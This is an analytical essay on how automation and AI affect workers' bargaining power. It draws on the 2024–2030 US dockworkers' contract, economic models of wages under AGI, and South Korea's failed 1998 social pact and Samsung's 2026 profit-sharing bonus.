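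USMX's *Master Contract* (2026) raises the top hourly rate from $39 to $45 in the first year and to $63 in the last. Someone on the top rate who works 2,000 ordinary hours a year will earn $190,000 more over the six years than at the old rate. The 1960 fund came to about $1,800 per worker, or $19,000 in 2024 prices. The ILA clearly got a much better price, although the two sums are not strictly comparable because the newer one includes ordinary pay growth and compensation for inflation.

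New workers did less well. Their starting rate is $27 an hour, rises to $30 in October 2026, and then stays flat. A beginner earns 60% of the top rate in the first year of the contract and 48% in the last. The gap closes after four years of service, so this is a milder form of the old division between insiders and outsiders.

Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*, written for union activists, reports that employers had been keeping half of the container royalties above a certain tonnage and would now pay them in full. At busy ports, this could bring each worker tens of thousands of dollars a year. The union takes 10% of royalties in dues, compared with 0.9% of ordinary pay, which gives its officials a particular interest in royalties.

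### What the automation clauses allow

The contract provides less than the "full protection against automation" that the president of the International Longshoremen's Association said it did. It bans fully automated terminals and container-handling equipment, but defines "fully-automated" as "devoid of human interaction". It also bans remotely operated cranes for moving containers between ship and shore, but employers may add cranes in the storage yard that a worker controls remotely, with software doing part of the job.

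An employer that wants new technology must notify the union before buying it and then negotiate with the local branch for up to 120 days. If they fail to agree, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the dispute before it goes to an arbitrator, whose decision is final. The union can therefore delay a machine by more than half a year but cannot veto it. The previous contract, in a clause Fortune quoted in 2024, barred semi-automated equipment until both parties agreed on staffing. The new terms still protect the union much more than those of 1960, which let the employer use a new method while the dispute continued.

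The contract requires at least one operator for each new yard crane while the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time. When it is serving only ships, the number is open to local negotiation. Before the text became public, Labor Notes reported that the union would gain a job for every semi-automated crane, including those already in use, but the printed contract keeps current staffing for existing cranes.

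The first serious dispute came within months. In August 2025 the ILA sued the Virginia Port Authority, a state agency, over new semi-automated cranes in Norfolk. The union complained that the cranes had gone up without the notice the contract required, according to WHRO's *Labor union sues Port of Virginia CEO over alleged contract violations* (2025). The dockworkers' employer, Virginia International Terminals, had signed the contract. It answered the union's grievances by saying that it could not comply because the port authority was buying and installing the equipment. The authority replied in court that it was not the employer and had no obligation under the contract.

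A federal judge dismissed the case in late February 2026. Chirls explains in *Court dismisses longshore union lawsuit against Virginia ports over automation* that the reasons were largely technical and the union may file again. One lawsuit is limited evidence about a six-year contract, but it points to a serious gap, because the clauses bind the company that employs the dockworkers and someone else may own the cranes.

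The financial penalty is also modest. A terminal that an auditor finds in violation must pay $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. That equals the basic pay of about 36 full-time operators at the top rate of 2025–26, so a large terminal could save more than the fine by breaking the rules. The stronger deterrent is that the union may withhold labour if the operator refuses to acknowledge the violation. Despite the promise of full protection, the International Longshoremen's Association's *Longshoremen Newsletter* (2026) still warned members in February about automation and artificial intelligence in ports.

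### A few people at the gate

Dockworkers can charge so much because nearly all of a country's seaborne imports pass through the few ports where they work. In November 2026, about 250 watchmen, who check trucks and employees at the terminal gates in Los Angeles and Long Beach, were negotiating a new contract. They were only about 2% of the workforce there, but employers said a strike would disrupt terminals handling more than half of the two ports' cargo, according to MarineLink's *Los Angeles, Long Beach Port Workers Extend Labor Negotiations* (2026). As the deadline approached, business associations from across the country urged a settlement (Schuler, *More Than 110 Trade Groups Urge Deal as LA-Long Beach Port Strike*, 2026).

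Machines can increase this power for the people who remain, since each of them handles more cargo, but the number who hold it has not fallen with every contract. The West Coast union had 11,401 dockworkers in 1975 and about 10,500 in 2002. If 250 watchmen are 2% of the workforce at Los Angeles and Long Beach, about 12,500 people now work at those two ports alone. Trade grew enough to offset the loss of jobs per ton. In an industry whose output could not grow so much, the same bargains would leave far fewer people with consent to sell.

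Employers automate to save on wages, but Labor Notes argues that they also want to reduce human control over the equipment partly to weaken strikes. The ILA's ban on fully automated equipment thus protects its leverage as well as its members' jobs. But the ban lasts only until the contract expires on 30 September 2030, when the union will have to bargain for it again.

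## How AI changes what workers can withhold

Dockworkers kept their leverage through sixty years of mechanisation because no port could run without at least some of them. Advanced AI could end that dependence on workers in many industries at once. An employer whose machines keep working through a strike loses little from it, which improves the employer's fallback in the repeated game, meaning what it gets if cooperation breaks down.

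### The repeated game with better machines

In that game, the employer earns 40 a year under the pact, 55 in the year it breaks the pact, and its fallback F in every later year. With a discount factor of 0.9, keeping the pact is worth 400 and breaking it is worth

55 + 0.9F / (1 − 0.9) = 55 + 9F.

The two are equal when F is 345/9, or about 38.3. Above that, the employer does better by breaking its word.

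The employer's fallback started at 30, so a conflict cost it 10 a year. Suppose machines offset a fraction m of this loss, raising the fallback to 30 + 10m. The pact fails once the fallback passes 38.3, which happens when m is about 0.83. If machines offset half of the loss, breaking the pact is worth 370 to the employer, which is too little to make it leave. If they offset nine-tenths, the employer breaks the pact, even though a strike would still cost it 1 a year.

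This calculation holds the terms of the pact fixed, but a union could offer the employer better ones. If a breach always brings the employer 15 more in the first year than keeping the pact would, the employer stays as long as the pact earns it at least 1.67 a year more than its fallback, F. With a fallback of 39, the union could save the pact by giving up 0.67 a year, and it would have to give up one more unit a year for each unit the fallback rose above 39. A pact could therefore survive after the union had lost most of its leverage, but workers would get less and less from it.

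The employer may also expect better machines. Suppose that each year, with probability h, machines arrive that make the union's cooperation irrelevant. From then on, the employer earns the same whether or not it kept its word. The threat of conflict therefore matters only for the years before the machines arrive, which lowers the effective discount factor from 0.9 to 0.9 × (1 − h). This employer cheats when the factor is below 0.6, so the pact fails once h is above one in three. If both sides knew the exact date, the pact could unravel much sooner. Neither side would have a reason to cooperate in the final year, so neither would have a reason to cooperate in the year before, and so on back to the present.

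AI could also raise the employer's income inside the pact, for instance if workers help to introduce it. If every payoff in the game doubled, the condition for keeping the pact would not change. The game includes only one employer and one union, although voters, customers and governments can impose losses too.

### When automation raises wages and when it lowers them

How far the fallback rises depends on how much work machines can do and how much capital there is to run them. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform every task humans can. They divide work into small tasks and rank them by the computing power a machine needs for each. Machines can do tasks below a certain threshold as well as people can, but only people can do the tasks above it. The threshold rises over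 time at a rate they take as given.

The model also assumes competitive markets and tasks that complement each other, so that a shortage of one holds back the rest. It can track wages and profits, but because a single representative household owns all the labour and capital, it can't show how many people would have to live on wages alone.

Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of capital and L the amount of labour. Labour is scarce, and a unit of it earns more than a unit of capital, as long as

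K/L > Φ / (1 − Φ).

Automation makes the economy more productive, which raises wages. It also crowds workers into the tasks that remain, which lowers them. The productivity effect is stronger at first, and crowding is stronger later. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples there are ten units of capital for each unit of labour, and tasks are very hard to substitute for one another. Their equations give these values when the amount of capital stays fixed:

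| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | 100% |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 | 91% |
| 85% | 9.5 | 6.0 | 63% |
| 88% | 10.7 | 3.4 | 32% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

The starting labour share is far too high for any real economy, but the pattern is still useful. As the share of tasks that machines can do rises from 80% to 91%, output grows by half while the wage falls by 85%. A union looking at its members' pay at the 80% point would find it higher than ever and see no sign of the coming fall.

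The stock of capital would grow, because automation makes capital more profitable and so encourages investment. More capital makes labour scarcer again. Korinek and Suh describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. If there are always enough tasks that machines cannot do, wages may rise forever. If human tasks have a maximum complexity and machines reach it, wages collapse however much households save.

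Their simulations include full automation within twenty years and within five. In both, the economy grows about ten times as fast as under business as usual, and wages collapse as full automation approaches. In another scenario, AI automates many tasks quickly but a long tail of harder ones remains. Wages collapse, then recover once there is enough capital to make labour scarce again. Unions might therefore have to negotiate a pact during the slump, when their leverage was temporarily at its lowest.

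*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) makes stronger assumptions: AGI can do all valuable work with a finite amount of computing power, or compute, and the supply of compute grows without limit. It also assumes competitive markets, constant returns to scale, and no scarce resources other than compute and human skill. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, and gives energy production and logistics as likely examples. Other work, perhaps hospitality or crafts, is supplementary. In the long run, machines do every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, but some supplementary work may stay human because automating it isn't worth the compute.

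People still earn wages in this economy, but nobody can earn more than the cost of the compute that would replace them. When all work is a bottleneck, output is

Y = A(Q + H),

where Q is the stock of compute, H is human work measured by the compute needed to replicate it, and A is the output from one unit of compute. Set A at 1 and H at 100. With 900 units of compute, output is 1,000 and workers receive 100, a labour share of 10%. With 9,900 units, output is 10,000 and workers still receive 100, which is now 1%. Their pay has not fallen, but all of the growth has gone to the owners of compute.

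The formula has a harsh implication for unions that Restrepo does not draw out. If every worker in this economy went on strike, output would fall by 100 and the owners would save 100 in wages, leaving their income unchanged. In the game, the employer's fallback would equal its income under an agreement that paid the market wage and exceed its income under one that paid more. Restrepo points out that today, by contrast, the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working.

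Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI, since they could set up a zone without AI and produce as they used to. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, find this much less certain. The argument compares full automation with no automation, but today's workers already live with a good deal of automation and could still lose from further automation. They add that AI owners might gain enough political power to pay workers less than they contribute. Restrepo accepts that the argument weakens if other resources are scarce, because the zone without AI would have to compete for land and energy.

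*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, a September 2026 survey by Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, separates AI software from the machines that run it. It assumes that AI grows faster than human cognitive work, that physical capital and thinking complement each other, and that each earns roughly what it contributes. While AI is only a tool, or can do only some essential tasks, human work remains scarce. Workers move to the tasks that machines cannot do, and the labour share eventually settles well above zero. Once AI can do every essential task, the income shares of both labour and AI software fall towards zero, and nearly all income goes to the owners of physical capital, including compute and robots.

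This account of partial automation is more hopeful than the table above, mainly because capital has time to accumulate. The three models differ on how abrupt full automation would be. Wages collapse in Korinek and Suh's model, while total wages rise smoothly in Restrepo's if the supply of compute sets the pace. But in all three, nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of capital or compute, so ownership would matter far more than it does now. Shares are distributed much less equally than the capacity to work. Growiec and colleagues cite a Gini coefficient above 0.9 for American public stock, on a scale where 1 means that one person owns everything.

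What workers can withhold depends largely on whether some essential work stays human. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues against Restrepo that the cost of human verification will limit growth, and that people will be needed to decide what machines should do, check the results and take on liability. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) focuses on physical work instead. If compute is limited, a high cost of automation may be enough to keep people in physical jobs. If compute grows without limit, people will keep those jobs only if at least one essential physical task is impossible to automate at any price, a demanding condition that Restrepo's assumptions rule out.

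Cost could delay automation for a long time. A study cited by Thompson and colleagues estimated that, for tasks computer vision could already perform, employing people would remain worthwhile for decades even if automation costs halved every year. Unions could keep their leverage during such a delay, so their position would be very different if it lasted twenty years rather than two.

### Where things stood in 2026

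The labour market had not clearly reached any of these turning points. Tang's (2026) International Monetary Fund paper on Sweden, *Labor Market Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, describes the evidence on jobs as tentative even for the United States, where people use AI most. Studies with different methods often reach different conclusions. Growiec and colleagues say AI's economic effects have so far been disappointing except in narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing, although the length of the tasks AI can reliably perform has been doubling about every seven months. They blame slow adoption and the time firms need to reorganise.

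Sweden is a useful case because its unions long accepted new technology on the understanding that displaced members would find work elsewhere. The share of Swedish firms with more than ten employees that use AI rose from 10% in 2023 to about 35% in 2025. Tang estimates that about 70% of the workforce is in occupations highly exposed to AI, and that AI mostly complements the worker in roughly 70% of those cases. That leaves about one worker in five in a job where AI is more likely to act as a substitute. The estimate is based on the tasks in each job today, and better AI could become a substitute in jobs it now complements.

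All of Sweden's software developers and database and network specialists are in the vulnerable group. Tang cites Swedish research that finds employment growing more slowly among young workers in exposed occupations. Nearly a third of recent information technology graduates have to work outside their field. Employers want experienced specialists and have less routine programming for beginners. As on the docks, the first people to lose out may be those who are not hired, and they have no job from which to strike.

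Data on the labour share are no more conclusive. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the US share stayed around 60% for over a century. Growiec and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found that AI development lowered the labour share across European regions. But the share also fell steeply without AI in Ireland in the 1990s and in Australia in the 1980s, so a fall alone does not show that machines are replacing people.

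The economist Dean Baker doubts that there will be an AI boom. In *Dealing With the AI Productivity Boom*, Baker (2026) points out that American productivity grew by about 3% a year from 1947 to 1973, more than doubling output per hour, and that wages rose with it. About a third of private-sector workers belonged to unions in the 1950s and 1960s, compared with just over 6% today. Baker attributes the decline to laws that made it harder to organise, and notes that Canada, which has a similar economy, has had no comparable decline.

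Baker would restore bargaining power by law, for instance by sending a new union's first contract to arbitration if the employer stalls. If the minimum wage had kept up with productivity since 1968, it would now be close to $28 an hour. Baker also wants a shorter working week, because the same amount of work could fill 150 million jobs at 40 hours a week or 300 million at 20.

If AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, this argument is strong, and the main obstacle to a pact would be weak unions. Ireland shows that the organisations matter at least as much as the growth rate, since wages in its modern industries lagged far behind productivity. But Baker's examples all come from a period when more output still required many workers. Halving the working week spreads the available jobs among more people, but workers keep the same income only if someone makes employers double the hourly wage.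 Unions could do that where employers need their members. If Restrepo is right about the long run, the unions Baker wants would have to win their gains before then.

### Would states still need their people?

A government could tax the owners of AI and share out the money even if nobody could strike, but Kulveit and colleagues question whether it would remain willing to. In their account, economies and states serve people partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because both need human work and thought to function. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

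Once machines do the work, states and companies no longer depend on workers. A state that lives mainly on taxes from AI profits has little need to keep its citizens productive or give them a say. Companies can use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which helps them grow further. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen gradually and without any AI system seeking power. In a milder version, people stay well off but lose influence over the economy. In the worst, they cannot meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Brutal governments of the past still needed people and eventually collapsed if they failed to support basic human needs, a limit that an automated state might not face.

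Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine describe a similar problem in their 2025 essay series *The Intelligence Curse*. They compare it with the resource curse, the tendency of some oil-rich states to neglect their people because the government's income comes from oil rather than taxes. A government that drew its income from AI would have just as little reason to pay for schools. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) also describes an unlikely but catastrophic outcome in which elites have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education and no incentive to support a basic income for displaced workers.

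Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios show society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the slide but none that slows it. In practice, people organise against technologies they fear, and may do so before the technology arrives. Jedlička is right that the path would be full of conflict, but conflict alone does not restore people's influence. A vocal movement may still lose if its members can no longer withhold anything.

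What governments already do for people who do not work is better evidence against the argument. Pensioners cannot strike, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, largely because they vote. Norway was already a democracy with strong unions when it found oil, and its citizens have shared in the revenue. Ireland relies heavily on taxing company profits, and its politicians still compete to spend the money on voters. These examples suggest that a state's need for labour is only one reason it looks after people. They are not conclusive, because all three come from countries that still rely on most adults to work, pay tax and staff the government.

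### What else people could withhold

The most familiar source of leverage is a job that all other work depends on. The 250 watchmen at the port gates of Los Angeles and Long Beach have this leverage, and in a partly automated economy such workers could become very well paid. But there would be few of them, and they could win excellent terms for themselves without helping anyone else. Employers would also gain the most from automating these jobs. In Restrepo's model, workers with a particular skill lose their scarcity premium when machines take over the last task that needs it, and their pay drops suddenly if better algorithms set the pace of automation.

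A law can prolong a bottleneck. Korinek and Suh consider jobs that a society reserves for humans even though machines could do them, such as judge and priest. If there were enough of these jobs, labour would stay scarce and wages would keep rising. But society would lose output by not using machines, and the loss would grow as machines improve, so the protection depends on voters continuing to accept it.

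Votes do not depend on having a job. The young and the unemployed have them as well as union members, which makes votes a broader basis for sharing gains than any strike. But elections come only every few years and cover many issues at once, and a new majority can undo what the last one did, as happened with Sweden's wage-earner funds. Thompson and colleagues also worry about owners whose wealth gives them overwhelming political power. A government today also needs soldiers, police and officials to carry out its orders, and the possibility that they will refuse is a check on what it can do. Carvalho expects military power to depend less on population as machines improve, which would weaken that check.

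Companies may not have to share the gains to maintain demand for their products, although many people assume they will. Owners can also spend their income, or invest it in more computing power. Kulveit and colleagues imagine an economy that keeps growing while almost all of its activity serves AI operations. A fall in wages would still certainly hurt many firms, since consumer spending is about 70% of American output. Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment*, predicts that demand will collapse, but this result is largely built into the model, which has wages fall exponentially as AI labour expands.

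Even firms that rely on ordinary customers have little reason to raise pay on their own. By Olson's arithmetic, a firm that makes 1% of all consumer sales gets back at most 1% of any pay rise it grants, and less than that as profit. A peak association that speaks for most employers, or a government, would have a better reason to keep up household incomes. The need to sustain consumer spending is therefore an argument for a national pact, but workers can hardly use their spending as a threat, because people who have lost their wages have little to withhold in a boycott.

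Workers and the public also produce the information AI systems learn from. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users bargain over it collectively. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero, and someone who sells alone gets little. A trusted organisation could represent a large group and negotiate payment, reporting by the AI company and limits on use. If the company refused, the group would withhold new material.

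This would resemble a union and have a union's problems. Competition law may treat sellers who agree on terms as a cartel, so Vincent and colleagues ask governments to create a clear exemption. AI companies can also collect material from the web without asking, or train on the output of another company's model. A writer outside the group could sell cheaply while the group held out. Most importantly, people cannot take back what companies have already used. As with the longshoremen's consent to machines in 1960, the buyer keeps the benefit after the payments stop. The group's leverage comes from new information, such as fresh research or reporting, and lasts only while AI developers cannot get a good enough substitute elsewhere.

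People need neither a job nor an organisation to take part in public unrest. Carvalho argues that advanced economies built their welfare states partly to head off socialist revolution. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, believe that anger over job losses could produce a worldwide labour movement strong enough to win a ban on advanced AI research, but only if jobs disappear quickly. If losses are gradual, governments can buy off one group at a time, and people may blame themselves for failing to learn new skills.

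They even suggest that campaigners might, for a time, oppose policies that slow automation or soften its effects, so that workers feel enough pain to act. They concede that this is ethically dubious and could bring an authoritarian backlash. A pact would do the opposite, reducing the pain in return for cooperation. Another weakness of unrest as a bargaining tool is that an employer or government gains from conceding only if someone can then call off the protests. Callaghan faced this problem in 1979, when union leaders could not control the local strike committees. A crowd of unemployed people without any union would be even harder to negotiate with.

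The state still controls things AI companies need, including land for data centres, a great deal of electricity, and courts that enforce their contracts and property rights. If Growiec and colleagues are right that compute and robots will earn most of the income in a fully automated economy, much of that income will come from physical things within some country's territory. A government could make permits or grid connections conditional on sharing the gains, without workers having to strike.

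A government has less leverage before a data centre is built, because the company can build in another country. Growiec and colleagues therefore expect taxes on capital to need international cooperation. Governments that fear falling behind a rival may also compete to offer AI companies lighter rules, which Carvalho regards as a likely route to concentrated power. Carvalho adds that dominant AI companies could stage the equivalent of a national strike by cutting off a country that had come to depend on their systems. Ireland's government already depends so much on tax from three companies that it would find it hard to threaten any of them.

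## South Korea, 1998 and 2026: from a failed national pact to a chipmaker's profit share

AI has so far given some workers more leverage. In 2026, demand from AI data centres brought Samsung Electronics record profits on memory chips. Its chip workers threatened to strike and won a share of those profits for ten years. South Korea had no national pact that could have spread those gains more widely. The government, employers and unions had negotiated one in 1998, but one of the two union federations rejected it within days and has stayed out of every national agreement since.

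### The accord of February 1998

The Asian financial crisis reached South Korea in late 1997. The won lost over 60% of its value against the dollar in three months, and the International Monetary Fund lent the government money on tough conditions, including a more flexible labour market. Kim Dae-jung narrowly won the presidency that December but had no majority in parliament. Like Haughey's government in Ireland ten years earlier, his was weak and needed partners in a crisis, so he invited employers and both union federations to negotiate.

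Baccaro and Lim (2007), in *Social Pacts as Coalitions of the Weak and Moderate*, explain why the new president needed both union federations. The older and larger, the Federation of Korean Trade Unions (FKTU), had personal ties to him and was almost certain to take part. The Korean Confederation of Trade Unions (KCTU) had grown out of the fight against dictatorship, and its members included the militant unions at the chaebol, large conglomerates such as Hyundai. A few months before the crisis, KCTU protests had blocked a law that would have made layoffs easier.

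The KCTU's leaders were the first to propose a negotiated response to the crisis, because they hoped to gain a say in policy. The accord reached on 6 February 1998 let employers lay off workers for business reasons and let agencies supply temporary staff. In return, teachers could form unions, civil servants gained workplace councils, and the unemployed gained union rights. The accord also provided 5 trillion won for job security and required companies to publish clearer accounts.

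Three days later the KCTU's leaders asked a special meeting of delegates to approve the pact. The delegates debated from 2 p.m. until 3 a.m., and 184 of the 272 voted against it. According to the federation's statement, *Korean Congress of Trade Unions rejects deal with government* (1998), some delegates said that a teachers' union was a basic right and that workers should not have to accept layoffs to get it. The delegates also demanded 10 trillion won for job security and wanted the heads of the chaebol to resign and give up their personal wealth. The KCTU's leaders stepped down.

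Choi's (2026) Korean-language history of these talks for the news site Pressian recounts that, despite the no vote, the labour ministry, the FKTU and the employers signed without the KCTU and the legislation went ahead. Employers could use their side of the exchange within months, and that summer Hyundai Motor and the parts maker Mando laid off workers. The unions had to wait years for part of their side. Lower-ranking civil servants could not form unions until 2006, and neither they nor teachers can strike even now.

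The KCTU joined a renewed commission in June 1998 and withdrew for good in February 1999.

### Why the large unions preferred to bargain alone

Baccaro and Lim put much of the blame on how the KCTU voted. In Ireland and Italy, ordinary members had a say on the pacts. About 1.5 million Italian workers took part in a consultation in 1993, and 68% approved. In South Korea, fewer than 300 middle-level leaders decided after three days, which was too little time to explain the terms to the members. Activists tend to dominate meetings, while a ballot gives cautious and militant members equal weight. This explanation is plausible, but South Korean members might have rejected the accord too, since it made layoffs easier at a time when unemployment was rising, from 2.6% in November 1997 to 6.8% the following spring.

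Union structure was probably a bigger obstacle. *Strengthening Industrial Relations and Social Dialogue in the Republic of Korea* (Baccaro and Lee, 2003), a report for the International Labour Organization, put union density at about 12% in 2001. It was 76% in the largest manufacturing companies but 0.9% in those with 10 to 29 employees. Regular workers in firms with more than 300 employees earned 32% more than those in smaller firms in 1997 and 48% more in 2002.

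Each large company's union could protect its own members by striking. Under a national pact, it would have had to give up some of its freedom to strike, largely for the benefit of people it did not represent. Such a union was the opposite of what Olson called an encompassing organisation. The chaebol unions refused to hand their bargaining rights to industry-wide federations, and they came to dominate the KCTU.

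Employers did not want a lasting pact either. They had gone along with the talks mainly to limit reform of the chaebol, and once the crisis eased they worked to undermine the commission. Their associations also had little control over how individual companies bargained, so neither side had a peak association that could bind its members to an agreement.

### National talks since then

Later attempts also failed to win the KCTU's support. In 2006 the government reached an agreement with employers and the FKTU while the KCTU stayed away. In 2020 the KCTU itself proposed emergency talks on the pandemic, but its delegates rejected the resulting draft, with 61.7% against, Asia Business Daily reported. Choi writes that opponents found the draft too vague on their main demands, such as a ban on dismissals, and that it also contained terms that hurt workers, such as lower pay during shutdowns.

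In September 2026 the KCTU agreed to three-way talks for the first time in six years, according to the newspaper Segye Ilbo (2026). The talks concerned new special economic zones, where the government wanted to exempt research and managerial staff from the 52-hour limit on the working week and to allow longer fixed-term contracts. Park Myung-jun of the Korea Labor Institute told Choi that the talks would probably end without agreement unless the government backed down. To do that, it would have to persuade the companies that had promised to invest in the zones.

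The KCTU's chair, Yang Kyung-soo, also wanted the federation to return to the Economic, Social and Labor Council, the permanent forum for national talks. On 7 October he put this to the delegates, but many opponents walked out before the vote and the meeting lost its quorum. Yang then left the question to the federation's leadership election.

That election is still undecided. Kim (2026), in *KCTU runoff begins Sunday as candidates clash over social dialogue*, reports that Yang won 36.0% in the first round and Eom Gil-yong 31.6%. The runoff is from 6 to 10 December. If the same people vote again, Yang needs about 42% of the two eliminated candidates' voters to win, and both of those candidates support Eom. Eom would negotiate only with the government. He says the KCTU gained nothing from the September talks, because the ruling party introduced a bill containing the labour exemptions during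 the talks.

A pact over the gains from AI would have to include employers. Yang is at least willing to meet them, but his agenda is a four-day week, a later retirement age, permanent jobs for irregular workers and legal protection for staff in very small workplaces. He has not asked for a share of profits, and the unions that have are negotiating with their own companies.

### The strike threat at Samsung

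Samsung's operating profit in the first quarter of 2026 was about 750% higher than a year earlier, according to *Samsung avoids strike as workers approve massive bonus deal* (Sobhan, 2026). Its rival SK Hynix had already agreed to put 10% of its operating profit into bonuses. Samsung's union said that SK Hynix workers had received bonuses more than three times as large as its own members' the year before, and that some members were leaving for SK Hynix.

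JURIST's *Samsung Electronics reaches last-minute wage deal with labor union* (2026) reports that union membership rose from about 6,300 in September 2025 to over 76,000 in April 2026. That is well over half of the company's 130,000 employees in South Korea. Unlike Australian workers under the Accord, Samsung's workers could see that the union's size would affect what they received.

Talks began on 16 December 2025. The union wanted 15% of operating profit for bonuses, with no cap on individual payouts. Management offered 10% and wanted to keep the existing cap of half of annual salary. The cap mattered more than the percentage. If all of the roughly 78,000 chip employees earned 100 million won a year, capped bonuses could total at most 3.9 trillion won, about 1.3% of the 300 trillion won Samsung was expected to earn in 2026.

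The union announced an 18-day strike from 21 May. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung strike averted as labor, management reach tentative deal* (2026) put the possible loss at up to 100 trillion won. On 16 May, Samsung's chairman, Lee Jae-yong, publicly apologised for the dispute. President Lee Jae Myung called for a settlement, and the government was ready to use emergency powers against the strike.

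On the afternoon of 20 May, the labour minister, Kim Young-hoon, stepped in to mediate, which ministers rarely do for a single company. The two sides reached a deal that night, about 90 minutes before the strike was due to begin. Union members voted on the deal from 22 to 27 May, and 73.7% approved it, Financial News' *Sorry for Causing Concern* (2026) reported.

The government only mediated, and the agreement settled pay and benefits at one company, so it was not a social pact. The president and a minister had backed a settlement, but the agreement contained nothing for the wider public.

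### The formula

The agreement puts 10.5% of the chip division's "business performance" into a new bonus with no cap. The agreement does not define the phrase, but Financial News (2026) reports that industry observers take it to mean operating profit. Some reports give 11.5 to 12% because they include an older bonus, which remains capped at half of salary.

The whole chip division shares 40% of the new bonus, and the other 60% goes to its business units according to their results. Only the memory business was profitable in early 2026. Staff in shared functions such as finance receive 70% of the memory rate. Loss-making units receive nothing from the 60%. They get the full common rate from the 40% for 2026, but only three-fifths of it from 2027.

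Samsung pays the bonus in its own shares, after tax. Employees can sell a third of them immediately, another third after one year and the rest after two.

The scheme lasts ten years and pays a bonus only if the chip division meets that year's profit threshold, which is 200 trillion won from 2026 to 2028 and 100 trillion won from 2029 to 2035. The Next Web's *The Samsung pay deal is the moment Korean unions changed register* treats the thresholds as totals for each period, but Asia Business Daily (2026), which gives the fullest account of the terms, and Digital Today's *Samsung Electronics management and union reach tentative wage deal* both say they apply every year. The annual reading is also more plausible because, at the expected rate of profit, Samsung would pass a three-year total of 200 trillion won within the first year.

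The next table divides the bonus equally among the 78,000 chip employees, and then among South Korea's 52 million or so residents.

| Chip profit for the year | Bonus pool | Per chip employee | Per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion won (from 2029) | 10.5 trillion won | 135 million won | 202,000 won |
| 200 trillion won | 21 trillion won | 269 million won | 404,000 won |
| 300 trillion won | 31.5 trillion won | 404 million won | 606,000 won |

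At a profit of 200 trillion won, an average chip employee would receive about $180,000 at the exchange rate of May 2026. The same money divided among all residents would give each about $270. Most of it would otherwise have stayed with the company and its shareholders rather than gone to the public. The contrast shows how much a well-placed group can win without noticeably changing the country's income distribution. A universal payment large enough to live on would need a far bigger source than a tenth of one company's profits, even in a record year.

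The bonuses will be very unequal. If profit reaches 300 trillion won, each employee in the division will receive about 160 million won from the common part, and memory staff will receive roughly 380 million won more. Including the older bonus, a memory worker on a salary of 100 million won could get nearly six years' pay. Someone in a loss-making chip unit would get about 200 million won, according to Financial News.

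The thresholds can leave Samsung's owners with less money when the chip division earns more. Samsung owes no bonus if the division earns 199 trillion won, but it owes 21 trillion if the division earns 200 trillion. The owners would then keep less than they would have at 199 trillion, until profit passed about 222 trillion. In a year that looked likely to end near the threshold, managers would have good reason to bring some costs forward. The union could find this hard to challenge because the phrase "business performance" is undefined.

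The formula suits an automated company better than Australian superannuation does, because the bonus pool is a percentage of profit and does not shrink with payroll. If Samsung earned the same profit with half as many people, the average bonus would double. The remaining workers would gain from having fewer colleagues, and the people Samsung no longer hired would get nothing, like the would-be longshoremen left out of the 1960 dock agreement.

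Employees have a vested claim to the shares they have already received, but future bonuses depend on a contract that ends in 2035. The union will then need enough leverage to win those bonuses again, at a time when chip plants may need far fewer workers.

### Colleagues, shareholders and suppliers

The angriest objections came from Samsung's own staff. Employees who make phones and home appliances were due to get shares worth 6 million won, about a hundredth of what a memory worker could get. A smaller union that represents them asked a court to block the agreement. Wccftech's *Samsung union workers approve the new wage deal* reports only 21.1% support for the deal in a union that also covers the mobile division. The head of the phone and appliance business wrote to employees, saying he knew many felt excluded.

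*KEF chairman urges cooperative labor relations in AI transformation at ILO* (Nam, 2026) reports that Sohn Kyung-shik, who chairs the employers' federation, complained about "excessively high performance-based bonuses" at an international labour conference in June. He argued that companies facing such demands often paid well already, and that the bonuses would widen wage gaps and harm long-term growth. He is right about the wage gaps, but Baccaro and Lee found that employers opposed collective bargaining above the level of the single firm, the method Swedish and Irish unions had used to spread pay rises beyond the most profitable companies.

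The new bonus costs shareholders about a tenth of the chip division's profit. Asia Business Daily reports concern that paying out so much of the profit from a sudden boom could put the company at risk. The terms limit that risk. Unlike an ordinary pay rise, the bonus falls when profits fall, and payment in shares gives staff a reason to care about the company's value. A strike could also have cost three times as much as the first year's bonus.

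Suppliers' employees get nothing under the bonus formula. On the day of the vote, Samsung announced that it would spend 5 trillion won over five years on smaller suppliers, an industrial accident fund, finance for vulnerable groups and small businesses, and AI education. This comes to 1 trillion won a year, about 3% of the bonus pool expected for 2026. Samsung's board will decide how to spend the money after talks with a compliance committee, so suppliers and their workers have no agreement to enforce.

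Other unions have begun to make similar claims. Workers at the internet company Kakao and four of its affiliates threatened to strike over demands that included 13 to 15% of profits. The Next Web reports that the labour ministry expected more mediated settlements at large companies within months. A series of such deals could move a good deal of money from owners to employees, but most of it would go to people at large, profitable companies, who already earn more than other workers. Very little would reach workers at small firms, where Baccaro and Lee found that hardly anyone belonged to a union.

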